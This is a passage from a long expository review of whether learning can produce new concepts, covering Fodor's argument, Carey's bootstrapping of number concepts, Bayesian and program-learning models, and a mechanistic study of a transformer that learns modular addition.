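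Some support comes from Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for more than thirty years. Alex could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of those sizes. He then learned to call the plastic numerals 1 to 6 by the same words, although nobody ever paired a numeral with a set. When he was shown two numerals in different colours and asked which was bigger, he chose correctly from the start. Pepperberg then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and afterwards that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. This training left open the possibility that 7 meant twenty, for example. But the first time Alex was shown seven things and asked "how many?", he gave his word for seven. When he had to pick out the set of seven or eight from three sets of blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12.

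One highly trained bird can't show how children learn, and Alex had no count list, so he must have learned differently. Carey also doesn't know how finely Alex could distinguish approximate magnitudes, so his "seven" may not have meant exactly seven. Still, he had never seen a labelled set of seven or eight and got no feedback on his answers. He extended his number words without testing guesses against examples, which would be impossible if Fodor's first premise were true.

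### When old concepts cannot express new ones, or the reverse

Learning to count adds to what a child already has, but some later changes seem to replace old concepts with new ones that can't be translated into the old ones. Carey uses a term from the philosophy of science for this, calling two sets of concepts incommensurable when beliefs stated in one cannot be stated in the other.

Carey's main example from childhood is weight and density. Many children use a single concept, roughly "degree of heaviness", for both. They say that a large piece of Styrofoam weighs something and that a small piece weighs nothing. An adult can't express this concept by combining WEIGHT and DENSITY, because it makes sense only if one doesn't separate them. The children can't express the adult concepts either. They can't state a rule for which things float, since the rule depends on density alone. Carey finds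 the same pattern among experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who did not separate heat from temperature.

The psychologist Carol Smith designed lessons that take children through the change. At the start, the formula

density = weight ÷ volume

tells them only that something equals something divided by something, so it is a placeholder like the count list. The children work with pictures of boxes that contain equal numbers of dots, and learn to calculate dots per box. They also meet a puzzle. They insist that a grain of rice weighs nothing, but they agree that fifty grains weigh something. A sensitive balance then shows them that even a fingerprint has weight. Eventually they match the number of boxes to volume, the number of dots to weight and the dots per box to density, and the two concepts come apart. Many secondary-school students never get this far.

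*Rebooting the bootstrap argument* (2011) raises two doubts about such cases. The first is that if learners get from the old concepts to the new ones by mapping between them, the mapping should serve as a translation. This doubt has a fairly good answer. Readers who want to understand the child's "heaviness" have to build it up from examples of what children say, just as the child has to build up DENSITY, so people can learn a concept that they can't translate into the ones they already have. The second doubt, about how to tell a change in meaning from a change in belief, is harder to answer. Perhaps the child had the concept of weight all along and falsely believed that very small things have none. Carey's evidence against this is that the child's answers about sorting, measuring and ordering things change together, but giving up a single false belief with many consequences could also produce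 that pattern.

### Does the generalisation lead to the natural numbers?

The best-known objection to the number case comes from Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite up to "nine", understand "one" to "three", and have just concluded that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. Fran then learns ordinary English counting, but a parent teaches Jan that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then restarts at "one". When they count twenty-one cookies, Fran says there are "twenty-one" and Jan says there are "one".

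Jan's words follow arithmetic modulo 10, in which only the remainder after division by ten matters. Whenever someone adds a cookie, Jan moves on to the next word, just as the generalisation requires. But Jan has only ten numbers, which repeat in a cycle, while the natural numbers never repeat or end. So the generalisation alone can't give a child the natural numbers.

This resembles Goodman's "grue" puzzle, but Rips and colleagues insist that it is a different problem. The twins are not choosing between rival rules that fit their evidence, because neither of them has any idea what comes after "nine". "The next word" simply has no meaning for them past that point. Three further conditions would give it the right one:

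1. The list has a first word, which never comes after another word.
2. No two words have the same next word.
3. The list contains only what one can reach from the first word by moving to the next.

These conditions are essentially the axioms that mathematicians use to define the natural numbers. A child who had worked them out would already have the concept and not need the generalisation.

Margolis and Laurence reply that the story gets the child's starting point wrong. Rips and colleagues say "one" stands for a property of collections with one object, but such collections also have the property of containing one or eleven or twenty-one objects. If "one" just means one, as defenders of the generalisation suppose, Jan misuses it when counting twenty-one cookies. Margolis and Laurence also think the important question is how children get concepts of particular numbers, such as FIVE and SIX,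 rather than the general concept NATURAL NUMBER. A person can have the concepts THREE and SEVEN without PRIME NUMBER.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answer that children often revise what their words mean. For example, a child may at first call shoes "shoes" only when nobody is wearing them. The paper also describes another system that the generalisation allows, in which "one" to "nine" permanently keep their usual meanings and the words from "ten" to "nineteen" repeat in a cycle. In the paper's musical example, a child who knows the notes C, D, E and F on a piano may rightly conclude that the next letter names the next white key, without knowing that the letters start again after B.

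Some real children think that numbers start over after a certain point. Rips and colleagues quote a six-year-old boy who told a researcher that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When the researcher suggested a million one hundred, he replied, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

This objection refutes the claim that the generalisation gives children the natural numbers, and Carey now agrees that what the child learns "is not yet the successor function", the rule that takes every number to the next without end. But it only slightly weakens the claim that a child with a count list up to ten has acquired SEVEN. Jan and Fran use "seven" the same way for every set they could count when they made the generalisation, and the boy who restarted at a million presumably knew how many seven was.

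The process could also go wrong because approximate magnitudes bunch together as they grow. Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, notes that five and six seem further apart than fifteen and sixteen, so a child who relied on these magnitudes might end up with numbers whose steps get smaller and smaller. Pantsar thinks culture prevents this, because adults draw children into counting games that match each word to exactly one object, and the practice keeps the steps equal. This is plausible, and it means that part of what makes the child's concept the right one is outside the child, in the games.

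### Do children really make the leap?

A different problem is that many children who pass Give-N don't seem to have made the generalisation. In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2012), Davidson, Eng and Barner tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers. In one task, a child heard how many things were in a box, saw one more go in, and had to choose between the next number and the one after that. Many children could not do this reliably for numbers they could easily count to. They did best with very small numbers such as five, and even children who could count past thirty had trouble with numbers like twenty-five. Many also could not say which of two number words from their own count list meant more.

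In a study of 100 children aged four to seven, Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017) found that children did not apply the rule to all the numbers they knew, or realise that every number has a next one, until they were about five and a half or six. That is roughly two years after most children pass Give-N. More recent descriptions do not fully reflect these results. *Counting, Cardinality and Conservation in Autistic Children* still presents the leap as an almost sudden understanding that each word means one more than the last.

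The results suggest that children first learn counting as a procedure that gives the right answer, and only gradually learn what it implies about the order of the numbers. Practice with the count list may matter more than a single insight. These findings are a serious problem for Carey's description of the last step, but less of a problem for the view that children gain concepts they did not start with, because a slow, word-by-word process could still produce new ones.

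If number words are essential to the process, people who lack them should be limited to the starting systems. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no count list, and of deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a sign language and communicate with gestures of their own. The studies found no sign that either group had number representations beyond the starting systems. The Nicaraguan adults live among people who count and use money, so their result can't be due to a culture in which numbers don't matter.

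In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects exactly when they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember it. They concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities over time and are not needed to grasp that two sets match exactly. If they are right, the Pirahã lack a way to store "exactly seven" in memory, but it is unclear whether they also lack the concept.

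Research on deaf children suggests that language matters at an earlier stage. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found that children who gained access to language later did worse on a task with small quantities. In an analysis of 145 children, those who succeeded on that task had about five times the odds of being cardinal-principle knowers, after controlling for age, family background and the timing of language. This fits Carey's view that children build counting on a firm grasp of small sets. But this is a correlation, and something else that helps children with both small quantities and counting could explain it.

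### Is the result new expressive power?

In *Innate and Learned*, Rey argues that a child can't use an analogy without understanding it. To see that moving along the list is like adding one thing to a set, the child must already grasp that sets of two and three differ by one. Rey concludes that the child had the concept ONE MORE before using the analogy, so bootstrapping takes for granted the expressive power it is supposed to explain.

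Carey replies that the child needs much less than that, only the ability to take two things away from three and find one left. The object tracker can already do this for small sets, but not for sets of six and seven. She agrees that both sides of an analogy must exist before anyone can line them up, but thinks the child spent the previous year and a half building them.

The philosopher Jacob Beck developed this reply in *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017). According to Pantsar, Beck thinks a mind needs procedures as well as symbols. Someone who infers P from "P and Q" follows a rule, but doesn't need a symbol that states it. Similarly, the object tracker has symbols for objects and follows rules that pair them off, but has no symbol for pairing or for number. The counting game adds rules from outside, such as stopping at "three" when there are three things. Bootstrapping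 then provides a word for what was previously only a rule the mind followed. On this account, the child needs no earlier concept of ONE MORE, which avoids the circularity that worried Rey.

De Benedetto and Poth (2024) are not fully convinced. In *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, they object that Beck never makes clear what counts as such a rule, since the term covers both innate habits of mind and laws of physics that students learn at school. They also ask how a rule turns a blank symbol into a meaningful one. They propose that learners repeatedly build models that combine features of two domains, as historians have found physicists doing. This adds detail to Carey's account, but researchers would still have to observe children building such models.

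Researchers have found no usable representation of "exactly seven" in two-year-olds, but they have found one in four-year-olds. The evidence indicates that learning the list of number words plays a large part in this change. Fodor's defenders can accept this and still say that the younger child could, in principle, have expressed the concept.

Whether children build number concepts they lacked before depends partly on the logic they already have. A logician can say that there are exactly two ducks in the pond without using a number: some duck x is in the pond, some duck y is in the pond, x is not y, and every duck in the pond is x or y. The same method works for seven ducks, but it takes seven variables and 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 clauses to say that no two of them are the same duck. If two-year-olds can think with SOME, NOT, AND, OR and SAME, they already have the concepts needed to compose "exactly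 seven". Carey guesses that infants' logic is mostly built into how they process things and is not available for composing thoughts, but in 2014 she described infants' and toddlers' logical resources as virtually unstudied.

Even if children have those ingredients, nobody could hold 21 clauses in mind while looking at a pond. The word "seven" would then let the child use a thought that was previously too long to hold in mind, as chunking did for the dax learner. Fodor would not count this as a gain in expressive power, because he set memory limits aside. Carey would, because she measures expressive power by what a child can use. Experiments can show which logical concepts a two-year-old has, but not which of these two measures is right.

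## Can a Bayesian learner reach concepts it did not start with?

Researchers can't yet say which logical concepts a two-year-old has, but they can choose the concepts a computer program starts with and watch what it learns. Much of this work uses Bayesian learners, which hold a set of hypotheses, give each one a probability, and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. This is what Fodor thought all learning consists of, so his argument should apply fully to Bayesian learners.

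### Why Bayes' rule seems to prove Fodor right

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after the learner has seen some data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the data came in. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h were true.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, works through an example with jellybeans. A friend has two bags. Bag A holds one black, one red and two yellow jellybeans, and bag B holds two yellow ones. The friend picks a bag at random and draws a yellow jellybean. The probability that it came from bag B is

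(1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.667

If the friend puts the jellybean back and draws yellow twice more, the probability that the bag is B rises to 0.889, because bag B always yields three yellows in a row and bag A does so only one time in eight.

Any probability that bag B gains comes from bag A. Perfors calls this the "law of conservation of belief". Suppose the friend owns a third bag that the learner has never considered. No series of draws will make the learner suspect it, because Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses in the sum. The five-symbol dax learner is in a worse position when the true rule depends on shape, because each of its 16 rules eventually gets an example wrong. Every likelihood is then zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. A learner that allows for mislabelled examples avoids this, but it still settles on whichever of the 16 rules makes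 the fewest mistakes.

This is what Fodor meant by belief fixation. Evidence moves probability around among hypotheses and never adds one.

### Learning what kind of hypothesis to expect

Bayesian modellers can make a learner more flexible by arranging its hypotheses in layers. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, who imagined someone emptying several bags of marbles and finding that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of that bag is black too. A single marble wouldn't normally justify this conclusion, but it does when combined with the more general belief that each bag contains marbles of one colour. Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis.

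Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, wrote a program that learns overhypotheses from examples. It estimates the colours in each bag, and at the same time it estimates two numbers that describe bags in general. One is β, the share of black marbles across the whole stack. The other is α, which is close to zero if each bag tends to have a single colour and high if each bag resembles the overall mixture. After one black marble from a new bag, a learner with given values of α and β should expect this share of the bag to be black:

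(α × β + 1) ÷ (α + 1)

The program starts with average values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. A learner that can't revise them will predict that 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% of the new bag is black, however many other bags it has seen. Kemp and colleagues' program first saw ten all-black bags and ten all-white bags, which pushed α towards zero, and it then predicted 99%. A value of α = 0.02, for example, would give 1.01 ÷ 1.02, which is 99%. When the twenty earlier bags were mixed, with between 10% and 40% black marbles, one black marble made little difference to the prediction. With α = 20 and β = 0.25, for example, the formula gives only 29%.

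Small children seem to learn overhypotheses too. Kemp and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Linda Smith and others, who taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories. Each category had two objects with the same shape but different sizes, textures and colours. After eight weeks, the children saw an object from a new category and had to choose another of the same kind. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time (65% in a repeat of the study), although children of that age don't usually favour shape. The program showed the same preference after training on the same eight objects. But children who had the training without the names did not extend the preference to new categories, although the program predicts that they would, provided they understood which objects belonged together.

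Kemp and colleagues' program could represent all the possible categories from the beginning. They gave it ten possible shapes, more than appeared in training, and assumed that it would recognise an unfamiliar shape as a shape. Learning an overhypothesis can still make a learner look as if it has a new ability, because it can then form a category from a single example.

Kemp and Tenenbaum took the approach further in 2008 with a program that discovers the overall form of a domain. The program chose among eight forms, including a tree, a ring and a line, and placed each item within the chosen form. It chose a tree for animals, based on their features, and a line from liberal to conservative for US Supreme Court judges, based on their votes. Kemp and Tenenbaum did not specify which form to use in either case, but they gave the program all eight forms at the start.

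However many layers the model learns, the programmer has to supply the one above them. Kemp and colleagues accept this and don't claim that a learner can generate overhypotheses "out of thin air". They hope to end up with a top layer so simple that nobody would object to calling it innate. If they succeed, they will have shown that people can learn a great deal with very little innate knowledge. That would count against the claim that CARBURETOR is innate, but not against Fodor's claim that a learner's starting equipment fixes what it can express.

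### A program that learns to count

Critics complained that Carey's account of how children learn to count was too vague, and that it assumed the numbers it was supposed to explain. Piantadosi and colleagues tried to answer both complaints with a working program. Each of its hypotheses is itself a short program, which takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The learner can write these with the following primitives:

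- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- operations on sets, such as picking out one member or taking it away
- AND, OR, NOT and IF
- operations on the memorised count list, such as moving to the next word
- recursion, which lets a program apply itself to another set

With these, the learner can write the knowledge of a two-knower: answer "one" for a set of one, "two" for a set of two, and otherwise give no answer. It can also write a program that counts:

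If the set has one member, answer "one". Otherwise, take one member away, apply this program to the rest, and answer with the next word on the list.

For three ducks, this program takes away two, returns "one" for the last duck, and moves along the list twice to reach "three".

The prior favours short programs and puts an extra penalty on recursion, which uses more memory and time. In the main simulation the penalty was a factor of e⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion. The learner received sets paired with number words. The words appeared as often as they do in transcripts of speech to children aged 20 to 40 months, and a quarter of the time a randomly chosen word replaced the right one.

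As examples accumulated, the most probable hypothesis went through the same stages as children. It handled "one", then "two", then "three", and then switched to counting and covered the whole list. Hypotheses that handle only small numbers come first because they are simple and still explain most of what children hear, since adults say "one" far more often than "seven". The switch to counting is sudden because no program lies halfway between listing separate cases and counting.

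Evidence can overcome odds of 72 billion to one against the counting program. A three-knower's program has no answer for a set of four or more, so it gives each of the ten number words a probability of 0.1. The counting program gives the correct word a probability of 0.775 and each of the others 0.025. On average, each example of a larger set therefore multiplies the odds in favour of counting by about 3.6. If the two programs were otherwise equally probable, about twenty such examples would cancel the penalty.

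The programmers choose the size of the penalty, though. With no penalty, the learner starts counting soon after it masters "one", and with a penalty of e⁻¹⁰⁰ it stays a four-knower for a long time. Penalties between about e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁶⁵ give roughly the pattern seen in children, so the model explains the order of the stages but can't predict when the switch happens. It also isn't meant to describe how a child searches. The programmers ran the simulation for a million search steps to make sure they hadn't missed a good hypothesis.

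To answer the complaint that they had built the ordinary numbers into their learner, Piantadosi and colleagues trained it on other data. When every set of two or more carried the label "two", it learned a distinction between singular and plural. When the labels started again at "one" after five, it learned a cyclic number system, though the researchers had to steer the search towards certain kinds of recursive program. The ordinary numbers were therefore one option among many. The cyclic system was at a disadvantage mainly because it takes a longer program, and that depends on leaving out a primitive for computing remainders. Piantadosi and colleagues left it out because there is no known reason to think that toddlers can compute remainders, and they accept that evidence of such an ability would change the model's predictions.

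These tests answer only part of the complaint. The learner starts out knowing that its words refer to the sizes of sets and that its count list never returns to an earlier word. The boy who thought that numbers start over after a million and ninety-nine had not yet worked out the second of these. The learner's primitives also include recursion and "next word", which together come close to what Carey's children have to discover. A learner with all these primitives could already have composed SEVEN in Fodor's sense. Piantadosi and colleagues more or less agree, since they say that new concepts come from combining old parts in ways the learner has never tried.

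Their account also differs from Carey's in a way that researchers could test. Carey thinks children make the leap by noticing an analogy between the first few numbers and the count list. The model would never make it from examples of only "one", "two" and "three", because a simpler hypothesis would explain them all. If the model is right, children who hear more about large sets should make the leap earlier. The model may also help explain why many children who can count out seven things don't know that one more makes eight, because the counting program it learns gets the right answers without containing any statement that the next word means one more.

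A related program, described in *One model for the learning of language*, starts from a few general operations and writes grammars to explain the sentences it receives. Some of these grammars have provably more computational power than others, so the program's knowledge can become more powerful as it moves from a weaker grammar to a stronger one. But the code in which it writes the grammars must have had that much power from the start, as Fodor claimed in 1975.

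### What a learner could form and what it has formed

Perfors thinks people find Fodor's argument puzzling because "hypothesis space" can mean two things. A learner's latent hypothesis space contains everything it could represent, while its explicit hypothesis space contains only what it is considering. She compares the learner to a typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian, so *The Tempest* is in its latent space even if nobody has typed it. But nobody can read or edit the play until someone types it. Similarly, a thinker can't compare hypotheses or reason with them until they are explicit, and Perfors counts only explicit hypotheses as concepts the thinker has.

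She also argues that learning could never add to the latent space. Any explanation of how a learner came to have a hypothesis from outside that space would have to describe some process, and that process would define a bigger latent space that had included the hypothesis from the beginning. The only exception would be a hypothesis that appeared for no reason at all, and nobody would call that learning. Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial".

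This is a good argument against anyone who wants a kind of learning with no built-in limits, but it's less clear that it answers Fodor's 2008 argument that a learner must already have GREEN OR TRIANGULAR to test it. Perfors replies that the learner first makes a hypothesis explicit by assembling it from simpler parts and then tests it, and that both steps are part of learning. Fodor would ask why the assembly counts as learning. If a program strings symbols together at random until something fits, it seems to have acquired its new concept by luck, as if from a blow to the head, rather than by learning.

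Rule and Piantadosi describe a reply to this by the philosopher Deigan, based on randomness. A learner that generates hypotheses at random can't count on producing a particular one again, so Deigan argues that the learner can't really represent a hypothesis until it has generated and labeled it. That may be right for random learners, but a deterministic learner would need another answer. A more general answer is that past evidence can guide which combinations the learner tries next.

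### Storing useful parts

Programs that do this are called library learners. They look for pieces that recur in their solutions to earlier problems and store each piece under a new name for use in later ones. The best-known example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It repeatedly searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, rewrites its solutions to find shared pieces for the library, and trains a neural network on solved and invented tasks to guide the next search.

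A library helps because it shortens the expressions a learner has to write. Suppose a learner writes expressions by choosing at random from ten symbols. It will write a particular six-symbol expression about once in a million attempts. If it stores the two halves of that expression as new symbols, it has twelve symbols to choose from but needs only two, so it succeeds about once in 144 attempts. But a six-symbol expression that uses neither new symbol becomes less likely, and now turns up about once in three million attempts. Total belief is fixed here too, so an expression is worth storing only if the learner will need it again.

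*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2024) looked for the same process in people. In four experiments, participants saw evidence about a causal rule in stages, wrote down their guesses about the rule, and predicted the outcomes of eight new cases. The main comparison was between people who saw the same evidence in different orders.

The order of the evidence might matter when a rule has two steps, such as "double it, then subtract one". Someone who first sees cases that involve only the doubling can store that step and then has only the subtraction left to find, while someone who starts with the harder cases may store a mistaken rule and keep patching it. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley found strong effects of both kinds. In *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022), an earlier version of the work, people arrived at the compound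 rule only after seeing the evidence in a helpful order.

A learner that weighs a fixed list of hypotheses shouldn't behave like this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the separate pieces of evidence, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. In the 2024 comparison of models, learners that store and reuse parts matched people's answers much better than a standard Bayesian learner or familiar models of categorisation did. Other kinds of limited search can also depend on order, so the experiments are stronger evidence against the fixed list than for any particular way of storing parts. They suggest that what people can discover from a given set of facts depends on what they have already worked out.

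### A mind with no expressive power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi's case against Fodor draws on all this work, but it begins with the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can imitate any other machine of its type. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a universal machine can carry out every possible computation. A universal machine can be very simple. Rule 110, for example, is universal, but it consists only of a row of black and white squares and eight rules that determine each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours.

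Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. People can also learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs written in them will do. If the mind is universal and concepts are computations, then the mind can already express every concept, and learning can't expand what it can express.

On expressive power, this agrees with what Fodor said in 1975, and Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that it refutes none of his premises. They argue against the picture behind his argument, in which a person without the concept FOX cannot express thoughts about foxes until they acquire it. For a universal mind, the difficulty would be finding the right computation among endlessly many.

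They also use universality against Fodor's 1981 claim that most word-sized concepts have no parts. A letter on a computer screen is made of bits rather than smaller letters, and a concept that nobody can define in terms of other concepts might similarly be made of simpler computations that have no names. That would explain why philosophers have failed to define verbs such as "to paint", and their failure would then be no evidence that the concepts are innate.

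This is a good point, but it establishes less than Rule and Piantadosi need. They show that any concept can be described as a combination of simpler computations, but not that a child's mind builds its concepts from those computations. Similarly, every number in a spreadsheet consists of bits, but a user can't write a formula that rearranges them. Rule and Piantadosi think it very likely that the mind can work with such parts, and they leave identifying those parts to future research.

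### What changes when memory is limited

Rule and Piantadosi think learning does add expressive power when memory is limited, as it is in people. Chunking let the dax learner write an eight-symbol rule without combining more than five symbols at a time.

The gain grows quickly when chunks can contain other chunks. With a limit of five symbols, five chunks of five primitives can form a larger chunk that covers 25 primitives, and five of those cover 125. The mind could reach a concept with 125 parts after storing 30 chunks, without holding more than five symbols at once. The thought "exactly seven", with its 21 clauses about which ducks are different, would be well within its reach.

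Rule and Piantadosi object that Fodor described the wrong learner by setting memory limits aside. He imagined a mind with unlimited memory and a limited set of primitives, whereas they think people have limited memory and primitives that could express anything. For the second kind of mind, chunking determines which thoughts are possible in practice. Examples determine which chunks are worth storing, so the change comes from evidence, unlike a change caused by a blow to the head.

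Turing raised a similar puzzle in 1950. He asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they should already describe everything the machine will ever do. He answered that learning changes less basic rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", while the basic ones stay the same.

### Counting possession in bits

Rule and Piantadosi's measure of possession, T(c) − R(c), is supposed to capture this gradual change, by subtracting what the learner still has to get from its surroundings (R) from the total information in the concept (T). The word processor with nineteen chapter buttons possessed nearly all of *The Hobbit*. One with a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences lacks log₂ 4,850!, or about 52,400 of the 587,000 bits, so it possesses about 91% of the book. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, because they used natural logarithms for this case.)

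The measure gives sensible values for some concepts. Someone thinking about carburettors right now needs no further information, so R is zero. A mind with only the simplest universal primitives would have to get nearly all the information for CARBURETOR from something like a course on car repair, so it hardly possesses the concept. The indigo bunting's mechanism for learning the stars could never produce CARBURETOR, so R is infinite. R can also be larger than T. If people are biased towards thinking of space and time as Newton did, they may need more information to learn RELATIVITY than it takes to state it. Rule and Piantadosi call such concepts "anti-possessed".

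Rule and Piantadosi also use this measure to answer Fodor's 2008 argument. Picking out a hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If the dax learner starts with 16 equally probable rules, it needs 4 bits to pick out SMALL OR RED. Once examples have raised that rule's probability to 0.9, the learner needs only about 0.15 bits. Fodor would say that the learner has merely fixed a belief about daxes, but Rule and Piantadosi say that it has also come closer to possessing the concept, so belief fixation and concept learning are not separate processes.

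This goes too far, because people can fully understand an idea they think is false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. A chemist who stopped believing in it would give phlogiston explanations a very low probability, and by this reasoning would need more bits to select them and so possess PHLOGISTON less than before. But the chemist still has the concept. Rule and Piantadosi could reply that R should measure how easily a mind can call up a concept, whatever it believes. That seems reasonable, but it brings back the distinction Fodor was relying on, between having a concept and believing something with it.

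T also depends on the code used to describe the concept. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose codes changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount. That amount makes little difference for something as long as a novel, but for a small concept it might be larger than T itself. In practice, researchers would need to know something about the mind's actual code before they could put a number on DOG.

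### Does this refute Fodor or change the question?

Fodor asked whether learning can enable a mind to express something that it could not express before, even in principle. Perfors, Rule and Piantadosi all agree with him that it can't. But this conclusion is weaker than it seemed, because it holds for any learner and doesn't imply that anybody is born with the concept CARBURETOR. Rule and Piantadosi's main achievement is to replace his question with a more useful one: how much does a learner with a given memory and given primitives still have to get from its surroundings? The chunking argument is the only part of their case that shows a gain in expressive power. Fodor could reject it only by insisting that memory limits don't count, but they do count for anyone who wants to know what a particular child or program can think.

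The concepts a learner can reach depend on its inputs as well as its programming language, and neither chunking nor universality removes that limit. A universal machine can compute any computable function of its inputs, but it can't change which inputs it receives. Suppose the dax learner had a complete programming language but was still told only whether each object is red and whether it is small. A small red circle and a small red square would look identical to it, and no program gives different answers to identical inputs. The learner could write down the geometry of a circle, but nothing would connect that formula to the objects in front of it, and on a causal theory of content the formula would not be about their shape. If the learner received an image of each object instead, it could build CIRCLE from patterns of light and dark.

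## Does training give a neural network new concepts?

A network that receives images has the raw material for the concept CIRCLE, but before training its weights are random and no part of it singles out circles. After training, some part often does. Lovering and Pavlick left learning out of their tests of Fodor's conditions because they thought hardly anyone would deny that modern networks learn concepts. But Fodor's argument, if it works, rules out such learning.

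### The objection applied to weights

A network's designer decides how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer and how the units connect. These decisions fix the set of functions the network can compute, one for each possible setting of the weights. Training starts from one setting, usually a random one, measures the network's errors on some examples, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. It repeats this many times, but every function it reaches was already in the set. The objection, as Rule and Piantadosi put it, is that training only selects among options that were there from the start.

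The fact that a network's options are fixed before training doesn't show that it already had its concepts. If a network has one output for each number from 0 to 112, no amount of training will make it answer "113". But at any moment the network has one setting of its weights and computes one function. It contains no list of the other possible settings, and standard training doesn't compare them. The untrained network is like Perfors's typewriter, which could produce *The Tempest* but hasn't yet done so.

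With networks, researchers can also check when a concept appears. They save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and run the same probes and interventions on each. If the early checkpoints lack a feature that the later ones contain and use, training produced it.

A defender of the objection can still say that training has not expanded the range of functions the network can compute. Fodor claimed this in 1975, and no experiment on a fixed architecture could refute it. The defender might add that changing weights is a brute physical process, like a blow to the head, and so isn't learning. This reply is less convincing, because the size and direction of each change depend on how wrong the network was about particular examples. A third reply is that random weights already contain the concept in a faint form, which training amplifies. The best evidence on this comes from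 networks that learn to add.

### Learning to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round, as they did for Jan, the twin whose count list restarted after ten words. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do these sums. They gave it each of the 113 numbers as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate order or size, so the symbol for 55 was no more like the symbol for 56 than like the one for 3. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

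The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on unseen pairs, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network was finding its answers. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k (the frequency), and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

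cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the angle for the sum. Angles start over after a full turn, which handles the wrapping.

An ordinary clock gives a smaller example, in which 9 + 7 is 4. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 7 is at 210° (cosine −0.87, sine −0.5). The first identity gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 120°, which is 4 o'clock.

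The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. With a single frequency, wrong answers can come close. On the clock, 3 and 5 would both score 0.87. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 5, and its neighbour 14 scores about −2.

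Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on these features by removing frequencies from its output. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

The checkpoints show when the features formed. At each one, the researchers removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network showed no sign of using them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, while the network's errors on unseen pairs stayed about as bad as before. Its answers to unseen pairs improved only after that, as the memorised answers faded. The new way of adding had formed gradually, well before it was noticeable in the network's answers. Some children who suddenly start passing a counting test may also have been learning gradually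 before it was noticeable in their answers.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That's a fair description of how the network does sums, and these features pass both the probing and the intervention tests. But a concept should be usable in many thoughts, and this network uses its angles for only one task. *Assign and Add* (2026) comes a little closer to showing this wider use. It reports the same circuit inside a network trained on a compositional arithmetic task, with one unit matching the theoretical prediction almost perfectly.

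### How general is the result?

Later researchers found that some networks solve the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods, Clock and Pizza. Clock, the method above, resembles the way people read a clock. Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and *Clustering and Alignment* calls it "unfamiliar, but interpretable". Both can occur in the same network.

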